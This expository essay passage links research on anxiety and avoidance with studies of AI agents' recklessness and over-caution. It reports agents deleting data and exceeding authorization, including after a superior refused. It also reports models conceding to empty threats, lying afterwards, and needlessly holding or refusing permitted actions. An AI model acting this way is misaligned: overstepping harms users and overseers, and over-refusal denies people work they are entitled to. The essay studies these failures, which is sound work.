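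A designer can test how a claim of disaster affects what an agent does by changing one part of the claim at a time. If the agent gives up more when the claimed harm grows but the evidence stays the same, the speaker can control how much it gives up by claiming a larger harm. The designer can also reverse the demand. If the agent does X when told that X will prevent a disaster, and avoids X when an equally unsupported message demands that, it is following the speaker rather than the evidence.

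### How language models respond

Experiments show that some language models give in to threats that would do them no harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business to get a concession. Each scenario has a version with a harmful threat and one with a pointless threat, in which the threatener would only waste money on something irrelevant to the victim.

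In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to any threat. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues don't report rates for these tests. They changed the instructions to get more varied responses and to discourage giving in to pointless threats, so their main results don't show how the models behave by default. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old.

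They suggest pointless threats are probably rare in the text the models learned from. When someone makes an odd threat, there is usually a reason to think the victim cares about it, so it is reasonable to predict that the victim will give in. But a model that responds this way is reacting to the form of a threat and may comply even when the harm is zero, so the break-even formula can't predict its behaviour.

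The main experiment tested *surrogate goals*, which are meant to make threats less destructive. The designer gives the agent an extra goal, such as preventing other people from burning their own money, and has it treat a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $100 on harming its owner. A threatener can then threaten to burn money instead, with the same chance of success, and the owner loses nothing if the agent refuses. Unlike a policy of refusing, a surrogate goal doesn't make threats less profitable. It works only if the threatener believes the agent has the extra goal.

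Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. A better method used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. GPT-3.5 trained on suitable examples matched the intended responses about as well, but the training had more side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, the trained model's choices shifted by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-prompt method.

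The harms in these scenarios are ordinary, such as damage to a business's reputation, so the results don't show what a model would do about an extraordinary disaster it considers almost impossible. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) comes closer to testing tiny probabilities, though with prizes instead of threats. It tested 28 models on the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. If the prize starts at $2, each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize. The expected prize is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount to play.

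When the researchers cut the game short or had the models play it repeatedly, many models' bids moved towards the exact mathematical limit, which would be $20 for a maximum of 20 tosses. Telling the models how much money they had often made little or no consistent difference. A model that bids modestly in the original game may therefore not be following a stable rule against long shots, and its caution could disappear when someone states the same kind of gamble with a finite limit. Finding out whether the same happens with threatened losses would require a separate test.

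## How exaggerated threat beliefs persist in people

Human anxiety is the best-studied case of a belief causing avoidance that keeps the belief from being tested. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient called Susie, who was afraid that people would mock her looks. She believed that everyone who goes into a coffee shop is very well dressed, so she stayed out of coffee shops. Like the robot that keeps to the road, she got no evidence that could correct her belief.

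Avoidance like Susie's can have several causes, and not all of them involve overestimating the danger. One person may think mockery unlikely but find the thought of it unbearable, while another hesitates before any action that might go wrong. A treatment for one cause may not help with another, so researchers try to distinguish between them.

### Fitting learning models to choices

Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models of learning and decision-making to study mental disorders. In a typical experiment, participants make a few hundred choices that can lead to a reward or to something unpleasant, such as a loud scream. Researchers find the model settings that best reproduce each person's choices, then compare the settings of more and less anxious people.

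Many of these models use a learning rule named after the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation).

The outcome is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single outcome shifts the expectation. If someone expects harm with a probability of 80% and has a learning rate of 0.3, the expectation falls to 56% after one harmless outcome and to about 2% after ten. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation is still about 28% after ten. If the person avoids the situation, there is no outcome and the expectation doesn't change.

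Other model settings describe how expectations affect choices, such as how much harm counts relative to reward. Raymond, Steele and Seriès (2017) point out in *Modeling Trait Anxiety* that a difference in a fitted setting suggests why one group reacts faster than another, which reaction times alone don't show.

The method has the same weakness as the simulator test for the robot's fear, which measured only the product of the trap's weight and its severity. Someone who refuses a small risk may overestimate the probability of harm or mind the harm more than other people do. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary the probability and size of the harm independently, or measure what participants expect.

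### Five causes of excessive avoidance

Researchers have proposed at least five causes, which can occur together:

| Possible cause | What differs between people | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|
| High prior on threat | The expectation of harm before any experience | In the first choices |
| Faster learning from harm | How far a bad outcome raises that expectation | In the change after each outcome |
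| Bias towards withholding action | How strongly an expected loss suppresses action | In tasks where acting prevents the loss |
| Greater aversion to loss | How much harm counts relative to reward | In choices that bring both |
| Pessimism about one's own later choices | Whether the person expects to get out of danger in time | In tasks with a later chance to escape |

Many animals avoid new things before anything bad has happened to them. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, interpret this as a prior that gives unfamiliar things a low starting value. This protects an inexperienced animal but can do harm if the value stays low once the surroundings become safer. They also review Shen and Dayan's model of how mice explore a strange object. The range from brave to timid mice was reproduced by varying both the animals' prior beliefs about hazards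 and the weight they gave to the worst outcomes.

**Learning from harm.** Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of a bad outcome each time, and a person's learning rate is 0.3 after a bad outcome but 0.1 after a good one. The person's estimate of the risk will settle around 25%, however often they repeat the activity. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so learning unusually slowly from safety has the same effect as learning unusually fast from harm.

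*Computational modeling of threat learning reveals links with anxiety and neuroanatomy* (Abend, Burk and colleagues, 2022) found signs of slow learning from safety. The study included 104 healthy people and 111 people with anxiety disorders, aged 8 to 50. Participants saw photographs of two women, ten times each. After one woman's photograph, 80% of the time, they saw her looking frightened and heard a 95-decibel scream. This never happened after the other woman's photograph. The researchers measured the participants' skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

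At first, participants also responded more strongly to the harmless photograph, but the response faded. It faded more slowly in people with more severe anxiety (standardised coefficient −0.24, p = 0.001). Anxiety was not significantly linked to how fast people learned to fear the other photograph. Participants couldn't avoid either photograph, so avoidance during the task can't explain the result.

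The estimates are rough, because each person saw each photograph only ten times in this phase. Abend and colleagues accepted a model if, in simulations, its estimated settings correlated with the true ones at just 0.2 or more. They also excluded 136 of the original 351 people, mostly because of missing or noisy data.

Other results on how people learn from harm are inconsistent. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) reviews a study in which people whose anxiety took the form of worry learned more from threat than from safety, while people with mainly physical symptoms learned more from safety.

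**Withholding action.** People and animals tend to hold still when they expect a loss, even if acting would prevent it. In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017) tested 58 healthy people and 43 unmedicated people with mood or anxiety disorders. Participants had to learn which abstract pictures to respond to and which required doing nothing. The right choice usually won ten points or avoided losing ten, depending on the picture. In half of the blocks, they might also get an electric shock at any moment, whatever they did. This threat was meant to make them anxious, and they received only four shocks in 480 trials.

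The model assumes that people are less willing to respond to a picture with a negative learned value. Suppose responding is better than doing nothing by 0.1, the picture's learned value is −0.5 and the person's bias is 0.4. The bias then subtracts 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) from the value of responding, so the person will tend to do nothing. This bias was stronger in the patients than in the healthy group (p = 0.042). The difference was significant under threat of shock (p = 0.006) but not without it (p = 0.17).

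Most of the patients had both an anxiety disorder and depression, so the study can't show that the bias comes from anxiety. The bias also wasn't reliably linked to how anxious participants said they were. Mkrtchian and colleagues note that people may learn to override the bias if they experience the outcomes, but people who avoid a situation in daily life seldom experience them.

Mahajan and Seymour describe a model in which this kind of reflex has more influence while outcomes are hard to predict and less as the person learns. If its influence stayed high after the uncertainty was gone, the person would keep avoiding something they already knew to be safe.

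In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) had 369 people make 200 choices online between two options. One paid a coin more often but sometimes played a scream, while the other paid less often and never played the scream. The probabilities drifted, so participants had to keep learning. The researchers then repeated the study with 629 new participants.

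In both samples, people who reported more anxiety during the task chose the risky option less often and so earned less on average. In the fitted models, this was because they were more sensitive to the scream relative to the coin. The effect was small, with a correlation of about 0.13, so anxiety accounted for less than 2% of the variation in choices.

Participants also set the volume themselves. Once the researchers allowed for how unpleasant each person found the sound, relative sensitivity no longer explained the link between anxiety and avoidance. No association between the fitted parameters and clinical symptoms replicated across the two samples. *A novel approach to anxiety level prediction* (2024) also reports greater loss aversion in its more anxious group, based on judgements of pictures and other stimuli.

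More anxious participants in the study by Yamamori and colleagues also learned more slowly from the scream, the opposite of what the learning explanation predicts. But when 57 people took the test again, their learning rates for the scream correlated at −0.45 with their earlier ones, so this measure is weak evidence about a person's lasting traits.

**Pessimism about later choices.** A person may judge a situation correctly but doubt that they will handle it well. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model of this by Zorowitz and colleagues. It uses Gaskett's rule, which averages the values of the best and worst available actions, with a weight of β on the worst.

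Suppose a walker is on a path that leads to a cliff. At every point she can turn back, which is worth 0, or go on, and a fall is worth −10. If β is 0, every point on the path is worth 0, because she can always turn back. If β is 0.5, the last point before the edge is worth −5, the one before it −2.5 and the one before that −1.25. She would give up a view worth 1 at that third point, although she could enjoy it and turn back safely. The fear spreads backwards from the edge even though she knows where the edge is and how far she would fall.

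*Self-Efficacy Effects on Symptom Experiences in Daily Life and Early Treatment Success* (2024) offers some indirect support for this. It followed anxiety patients in daily life and found that those who started with more confidence in their ability to cope were less likely to avoid things. Each additional unit of confidence was associated with roughly half the odds of avoidance. This is a correlation, and frequent avoidance may itself reduce patients' confidence.

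Each of these studies examines only some of the five causes, and the effects are modest. Raymond and colleagues think frequent anxiety is unlikely to have the same cause in everyone who has it. If they are right, comparing group averages could hide several kinds of patient.

### When hesitation is the right response

Some behaviour that looks like a bias is sensible in the environment where it developed. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, asked why anxious animals wait before approaching food. A predator often watches the same food and loses interest after a while. If the danger fades faster than the food disappears, waiting briefly is better than going at once.

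Suppose the food is worth 1 and the chance that it is still there halves every ten seconds. The expected loss from the predator is 0.8 if the animal goes immediately, and halves with every two seconds it waits. The animal's expected net gain is 0.2 if it goes at once, about 0.57 if it waits five seconds and 0.48 if it waits ten. If the predator is twice as dangerous, the best wait rises from five to 7.5 seconds. If the danger stays constant over time, waiting only risks losing the food, so the animal should go at once or not at all.

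Bach tested twenty people in a computer game where they could leave a safe corner to collect tokens while a predator slept. If it woke while they were out, they lost everything they had collected in that round. Waiting did not reduce the danger, yet players waited longer when the predator was more likely to wake and when they had more tokens to lose. They behaved as if the danger would fade, which would be a good assumption outdoors but was wrong in this game.

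The same pattern appeared in three further experiments. In one, Bach replaced the predator with "static interference" that could disrupt a lever. Players waited less overall but still waited longer when the risk or possible loss was larger, which a fixed reflex triggered by predators wouldn't explain.

In the first two experiments, people who were generally more anxious didn't wait longer overall, but the threat and the possible loss affected their waiting times differently than they affected those of less anxious people. Bach says this would fit a different prior about how danger changes over time. So before calling that prior exaggerated, one would need to know which environment it came from and whether that environment has changed.

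### Learning traps and the hot stove effect

People without an anxiety disorder also hold on to false beliefs by avoiding the evidence. The *hot stove effect* is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, even a cold one. Suppose a restaurant is good on 80% of evenings. One first-time visitor in five has a bad meal and may never return. The others go back and learn what it is usually like. Overly unfavourable impressions therefore tend to last longer than overly favourable ones, which return visits correct.

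Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a *learning trap* as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. A person could leave a learning trap at any time by trying the option they avoid, which is not true of the other traps in this subject. Rich and Gureckis studied one that arises when people pay attention to only some features of what they see.

For example, suppose that a person loses 1 by opening a parcel that is both blue and square, and gains 1 by opening any other. Someone who loses on a blue square parcel and notices only the colour will avoid every blue parcel. If there are two colours and two shapes, and all four combinations are equally common, this person gains an average of 0.5 per parcel offered, instead of the 0.75 they would gain by avoiding only the blue square ones. They gain from every parcel they still open, so their experience seems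 to confirm the rule. In a series of experiments, Rich and Gureckis found that people reliably fell into this kind of trap, even with interventions that should have helped them avoid it.

In five experiments, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025, *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*) let trapped learners observe a partner who used the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most did not. The robot learned from its mentor's choices because it knew how those choices depended on the state of the bridge, whereas a person watching a partner has to work out the partner's rule first.

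In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) asked whether such beliefs last longer when people are trying to avoid something bad. The experiment used two bags of balls with identical contents. The computer made the first 16 draws, taking 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, with the same 3-to-1 ratio of colours from each bag. People tend to associate the more common bag with the more common colour, so one bag can seem better than the other. Participants then chose freely between the bags.

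In the first experiment, with 300 people, one colour earned points and the other earned nothing, and the false impression didn't last. In the second, one colour brought a loss and the other brought nothing. This time people showed signs of a lasting bias, both in their choices and in their estimates of what the bags contained. An earlier study by Harris and colleagues, which combined gains and losses, had found a lasting bias when gains were common. The new results suggest that the losses may have been important for that effect, although Vanlooy and colleagues tested gains and losses in separate experiments.

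Fast learning can make such a trap worse. *Predator or provider?* (2022) simulated animals that meet both dangerous and harmless humans. Animals that gave more weight to their latest encounter were more likely to end up avoiding humans altogether, and from then on they could not learn to stay. Where few humans were dangerous, they gave up benefits needlessly, but where even a few were deadly, avoidance could save their lives.

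### Why avoidance alone cannot create a fear

Moutoussis and colleagues object to the idea that avoidance explains anxiety disorders, because avoidance can slow the correction of a belief but can't by itself strengthen it.

Suppose Susie is 80% sure that coffee shops are dangerous for her, and expects to be mocked on 30% of visits if they are. If she stays away, she remains 80% sure. If she goes in and nobody mocks her, Bayes' rule lowers this to about 74%, and ten such visits would lower it to about 10%. As long as coffee shops are safe, each occasion either leaves her fear unchanged or reduces it. Evidence from elsewhere could still raise her fear, as when the robot's trips by road ruled out a third hypothesis, but her avoidance would not be the cause.

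An animal experiment shows how such a fear can wear off. Researchers gave rodents an inescapable shock about ten seconds after a light came on. They then switched the shocks off and let the animals jump a barrier to safety. Within 20 trials the animals were jumping quickly, and they kept doing so for many more. But sometimes they jumped a little late and found that nothing happened. They gradually waited longer, and after 270 trials they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

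These small lapses had the same effect as random exploration. A Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior never lapses, so its fear can last forever. Patients do lapse, yet their disorders often persist and grow, so Moutoussis and colleagues conclude that something else must sustain them.

One proposed explanation is that some people interpret a harmless outcome as a narrow escape. Gamblers make a similar mistake when they need a six, roll a five and conclude that a six is close. If Susie left a coffee shop anxious but unharmed, she might decide that something terrible had almost happened. If she thinks such a visit is twice as likely when the shop is dangerous as when it is safe, one visit would raise her belief in the danger from 80% to about 89%, and each further visit like it would raise that belief more.

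In time, she should notice that these narrow escapes never turn into disasters. Moutoussis and colleagues propose that anxious people may focus so much on the threat that they ignore the harmless explanation, as if its prior were zero. This is the opposite of the reckless agent's mistake and just as hard to correct with evidence. The proposal is still a hypothesis, which they suggest testing with a gambling task in which people narrowly miss large losses.

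The fear may begin with real harm, as it did for the rodents, or with a general belief that leads a person to expect many bad events after one. Moutoussis and colleagues give the example of a man who believes that a big setback means harm in every area of his life. After failing one job interview, he concludes that he will never succeed and stops applying, which protects a belief that had already become strong.

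### Exposure therapy as a planned test

Cognitive behavioural therapy treats such fears partly by arranging tests. In a *behavioural experiment*, the patient rates how strongly they hold a belief from 0 to 100%, does something that could provide evidence about it, and compares the result with what they predicted. Susie stood outside a coffee shop for an hour, out of sight of anyone inside, and noted what people were wearing. Most were casually dressed, and she said this gave her the courage to start going in. Her first test, like the robot's inspection of the bridge from the bank, gave her evidence without exposing her to what she feared.

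In *exposure therapy*, the patient enters the feared situation, usually in gradual steps. In exposure with response prevention, the patient also gives up *safety behaviours*, the things they normally do there to prevent the disaster they expect, such as sitting in a hidden corner or keeping a coat on to cover their clothes.

Safety behaviours make a test much less informative. Suppose that hiding in the corner would reduce Susie's chance of being mocked on each visit to a dangerous coffee shop from 30% to 3%. Ten uneventful visits would lower her belief that the shop is dangerous only from 80% to about 75%, because she could reasonably credit the corner for her safety. If she sat in the open, the same ten visits would lower it to 10%.

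Moutoussis and colleagues simulated this treatment with a learning agent based on the rodent experiment. While the agent could escape early, it learned almost nothing about the later stages, where the shock used to come. When they blocked the escape and left the shock off, it learned that those stages were harmless. The treatment only had to reduce the fear enough for the agent to stop escaping, after which ordinary experience removed what remained. Similarly, the test has to bring the robot's weight on disaster below the break-even weight.

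In England, exposure with response prevention is the first-line treatment for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and related methods have worked for many other disorders, including depression. Moutoussis and colleagues consider learning-based therapies effective but say it is still uncertain how they work. Patients may improve because they expect less harm or, as Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest, because practice has weakened their habit of withholding action.

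Some patients learn in therapy but don't benefit in daily life, and fear sometimes returns after successful treatment. A common explanation, which Yamamori and Robinson describe, is that the patient forms a new memory of safety that competes with the old fear instead of replacing it. In one experiment they review, fear was more likely to return in people who tended to form a separate memory than in people who revised the original one. Rodents revised the original memory more, and their fear returned less, when shocks were reduced gradually than when they stopped abruptly. But people with post-traumatic stress disorder who relived their trauma were less likely than others to form separate safety memories, so the explanation is incomplete.

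### How far the comparison with designed agents goes

Protection can spoil a test for an agent for the same reason it can for a person. A robot that crosses a bridge only while held up by a crane learns little about whether the bridge can carry it.

The comparison fails mainly because therapists test fears that they already have good reason to consider false. Many people visit coffee shops without suffering lasting harm, and if someone did mock Susie, she could recover. No therapist would treat a fear of live electrical cables by having the patient touch one. A bridge that nobody has crossed has no record of safe crossings, and the first attempt could be fatal. The success of exposure therapy therefore doesn't suggest that most untested fears are false, or that an agent should test them.

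A designer can often use an existing record of outcomes without exposing the agent to the feared situation. If ten thousand similar robots have crossed a bridge safely, the designer can add those crossings to the agent's data, and Bayes' rule will lower the weight on disaster. Such evidence often isn't enough for a person. Moutoussis and colleagues quote a patient who took an unanswered email as proof that someone hated her. She could tell herself that the other woman was probably busy, but this did not calm her.

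## Judging language-model agents that have no written prior

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools like email, a file system or a payment service. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, but it doesn't produce an explicit list of hypotheses with a weight for each. Designers can therefore judge whether the agent is reckless or over-cautious only from its behaviour.

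Training could plausibly produce either fault. This is an interpretation, because none of the studies below traces an agent's errors to its training. Suppose the trainer gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 for a question or refusal. If a harmful action also gets 0, acting never scores worse than asking, however likely the harm. If a harmful action gets −99, asking scores better on average once the probability of harm exceeds 1%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that rewarding completion favours agents that act. The text a model learns from may strengthen this tendency if it mostly shows people carrying out commands and seldom stopping to ask.

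Rewarding a model for refusing could have the opposite effect. For example, if the dangerous requests in training often mention deleting data, the model may learn to refuse any request that mentions deleting data, even when the deletion is harmless.

### Destructive and unauthorised actions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, file storage and command-line access to their own virtual machines. The paper presents eleven case studies of failures and five of unsuccessful attempts to cause them.

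In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. It asked the researcher to confirm, then carried out the reset. Ash's owner had to reinstall the email software, and the message was still on the provider's server. Asking for confirmation didn't prevent the damage, because Ash asked someone with no authority over the mailbox.

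The same agents could also be too hesitant. They tended to ask for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even when told to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, but did not estimate how often they do.

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured rates of catastrophic action in 14,400 simulations with twelve models. In 4,800 of these, the agent managed a war or a biology laboratory for up to 30 rounds. It chose from a short list of actions, one of them catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. A second model reported the results and made about 75% of them bad to put the agent under pressure. The agent could ask a superior for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the superior always refused.

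Most models took that action in 13% to 99% of runs, sometimes after the superior had refused. The other 9,600 simulations tested whether agents lied about it afterwards. The models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old. The catastrophic action was also wrong in every scenario, so an agent that never did anything drastic would have scored perfectly.

More recent studies use ordinary office and programming tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents about 7,500 times on harmless requests. When asked to tidy a folder, three out of four agents deleted the only copy of some important passwords. The rate of such unrequested actions depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. It was 5.4% to 27.7% with permissive harnesses and 0.2% to 4.5% with one that asks before continuing. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone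 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, so a designer has to test the model and harness together. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions on 19.5% of harmless tasks across twenty combinations of agent and model.

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues reported in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents overstepped their authorization at a similar average rate, 19.2% over 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Many of these actions did no direct harm, and agents overstepped about as often when the action was harmful (17.9%) as when it was not (20.8%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

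Ji and colleagues tested how agents respond to higher stakes. They gave 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, to five combinations of model and harness, and worded each request in 32 ways. Some versions placed the task on an isolated system, others on a shared or live one where a mistake would spread. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on isolated systems and 64.0% on shared ones. A robot that gives a trap zero weight also behaves the same when the stakes rise, but so would an agent that didn't notice the system was shared.

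Many of the requests were deliberately vague about what to change. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They asked the user a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and harness.

### Needless refusals and confirmation requests

A test that presents the decision directly can give almost the opposite result. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) described 106 workplace decisions to models in 30 configurations. For each decision, the model had to approve the proposed action or hold it for review. The models held 28.1% of the actions they should have approved and approved 1.0% of those they should have held.

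In many of the needless holds, the action resembled a known scandal but the evidence showed that the usual problem was absent. For example, all 30 configurations held an increase in a customer's credit limit even though signed checks had found it fair. Whether a hold is needless is partly a matter of judgement, and the rate of needless holds rose to 41.1% when Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other raters. The models also only read about these actions rather than carrying them out.

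Agents seem to do much better when the user gives a clear yes or no. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The agents carried out none of the 300 actions the user had refused and completed 293 of the 300 the user had approved. In several of the seven failures, the agent asked the user to confirm something they had already approved.

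Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts they get from the company's coding agent in everyday use. Most of these prompts were probably unnecessary, but Anthropic thinks many people approve them without reading, so we can't tell from the approval rate how many were.

Frequent approval prompts don't guarantee safety either. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check replaced most of the prompts. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

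### Measuring both errors on the same model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured both errors by changing only what an agent could see. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight booked for Sophia Silva. If two bookings match the name, the agent should ask which one the user means. The table shows how often agents acted without asking, averaged over all the tasks:

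| What the search shows | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models made almost no errors of either kind when the search gave them enough information. When the search hid the second record, the models acted almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If nothing an agent can look up differs between two situations, it is equally likely to act in both before it asks a question. The robot had the same difficulty with a crack that it couldn't see from the bank.

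The note made the newest models cautious, but they also acted in fewer than 15% of runs when the note appeared and only one record existed. Most of the earlier agents could report the count of two when asked separately, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. A model's statements about a risk can therefore be a poor guide to its actions.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or conflicting evidence, that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures to stop happened after a tool had already shown the agent the problem.

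Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both this study and the one by Serdar and Mertayak, and looks like a different agent in each:

| Test | Failed to act when it should | Failed to stop when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Serdar and Mertayak | 36–41% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 9.5% | 34.6% |

One likely reason is that the first test asks the model directly whether an action may go ahead, while in the second the agent has to notice the problem while working. The tasks and scoring also differ. The second test counts a botched task as a failure to act, and it counts a harmless run as a failure to stop if the agent didn't explain why it had stopped. The same model can therefore seem over-cautious as a reviewer and reckless as a worker, so a designer needs results from the role the agent will have.

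### When the better agent changes

To compare two agents, a designer can start from the four possible results of a request. The table counts a needless refusal as a cost of 1 and a disaster as a cost of C:

| | Agent acts | Agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | Useful work, cost 0 | Needless refusal, cost 1 |
| **Harmful action** | Disaster, cost C | Disaster avoided, cost 0 |

If a share *h* of requests is harmful, and the agent declines a share *r* of the harmless ones and carries out a share *d* of the harmful ones, its average cost per request is

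(1 − h) × r + h × d × C.

A needless question usually costs less than a refusal, so the designer can count it as a fraction of 1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 make a good example, because they got both tasks right in almost the same share of the pairs used by Liu and colleagues (59.5% and 59.4%). Gemini failed to act in 9.5% of cases and to stop in 34.6%. For Opus, the figures were 23.5% and 21.0%. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and treat every failure as a needless refusal or a disaster, although some were neither. The expected costs per 1,000 requests are:

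| Agent | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 441 | 3,555 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 256 | 445 | 2,335 |
| Always acts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Always declines | 999 | 999 | 999 |

Gemini is the better of the two models when a disaster is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, and Opus is better when it is 10,000 times as bad. The ranking reverses at a ratio of about 1,030. If one request in 100 is harmful, it reverses at about 100, so the designer has to estimate how common harmful requests are as well as how bad they are.

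The last two rows show whether either model's judgement is worth using. At C = 100, an agent that always acts does better than both models, provided it never botches a task. At C = 10,000, declining every task leads to less than half the loss of using Opus, so neither model should act without further checks at these error rates.

The similar scores on the pairs hide these differences because the test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks and counts both kinds of error the same. That amounts to assuming that half of all requests are harmful and that a disaster is no worse than a needless refusal.

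### Why one low error rate proves little

An agent can avoid every reckless action by always declining, or every needless refusal by always acting, without using any judgement. In the test by Serdar and Mertayak, GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning switched off approved none of the 50 actions it should have held, but it also held 80% of those it should have approved. Gemini 3 Flash erred more often by acting. In the test by Liu and colleagues, it passed 91.7% of the tasks where it should have acted, but only 43.6% of those where it should have stopped.

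Like a long run of agreement with a mentor, a small test with zero errors does not rule out a serious risk. After 50 independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, and after 300 it could be 1%.

A low rate may also depend on the wording of the test. Qu and colleagues found no unrequested actions in scenarios where the request stated what Claude Code was allowed to do. When they removed only that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%. Few users write out such limits, so what they would see is probably closer to 17.1%.

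Measuring both errors also shows whether a change has made an agent better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or only less willing to act. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised. In the runs where the search showed one record and a count of two, the rate at which the earlier agents acted fell from 54% to 9%. But most of them also became much less likely to act when there was only one record. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason worked better. The rate at which the model looked up the second record rose from under 10% of runs to over 90%. It acted in fewer than 5% of the ambiguous cases and still acted in nearly all of the clear ones.
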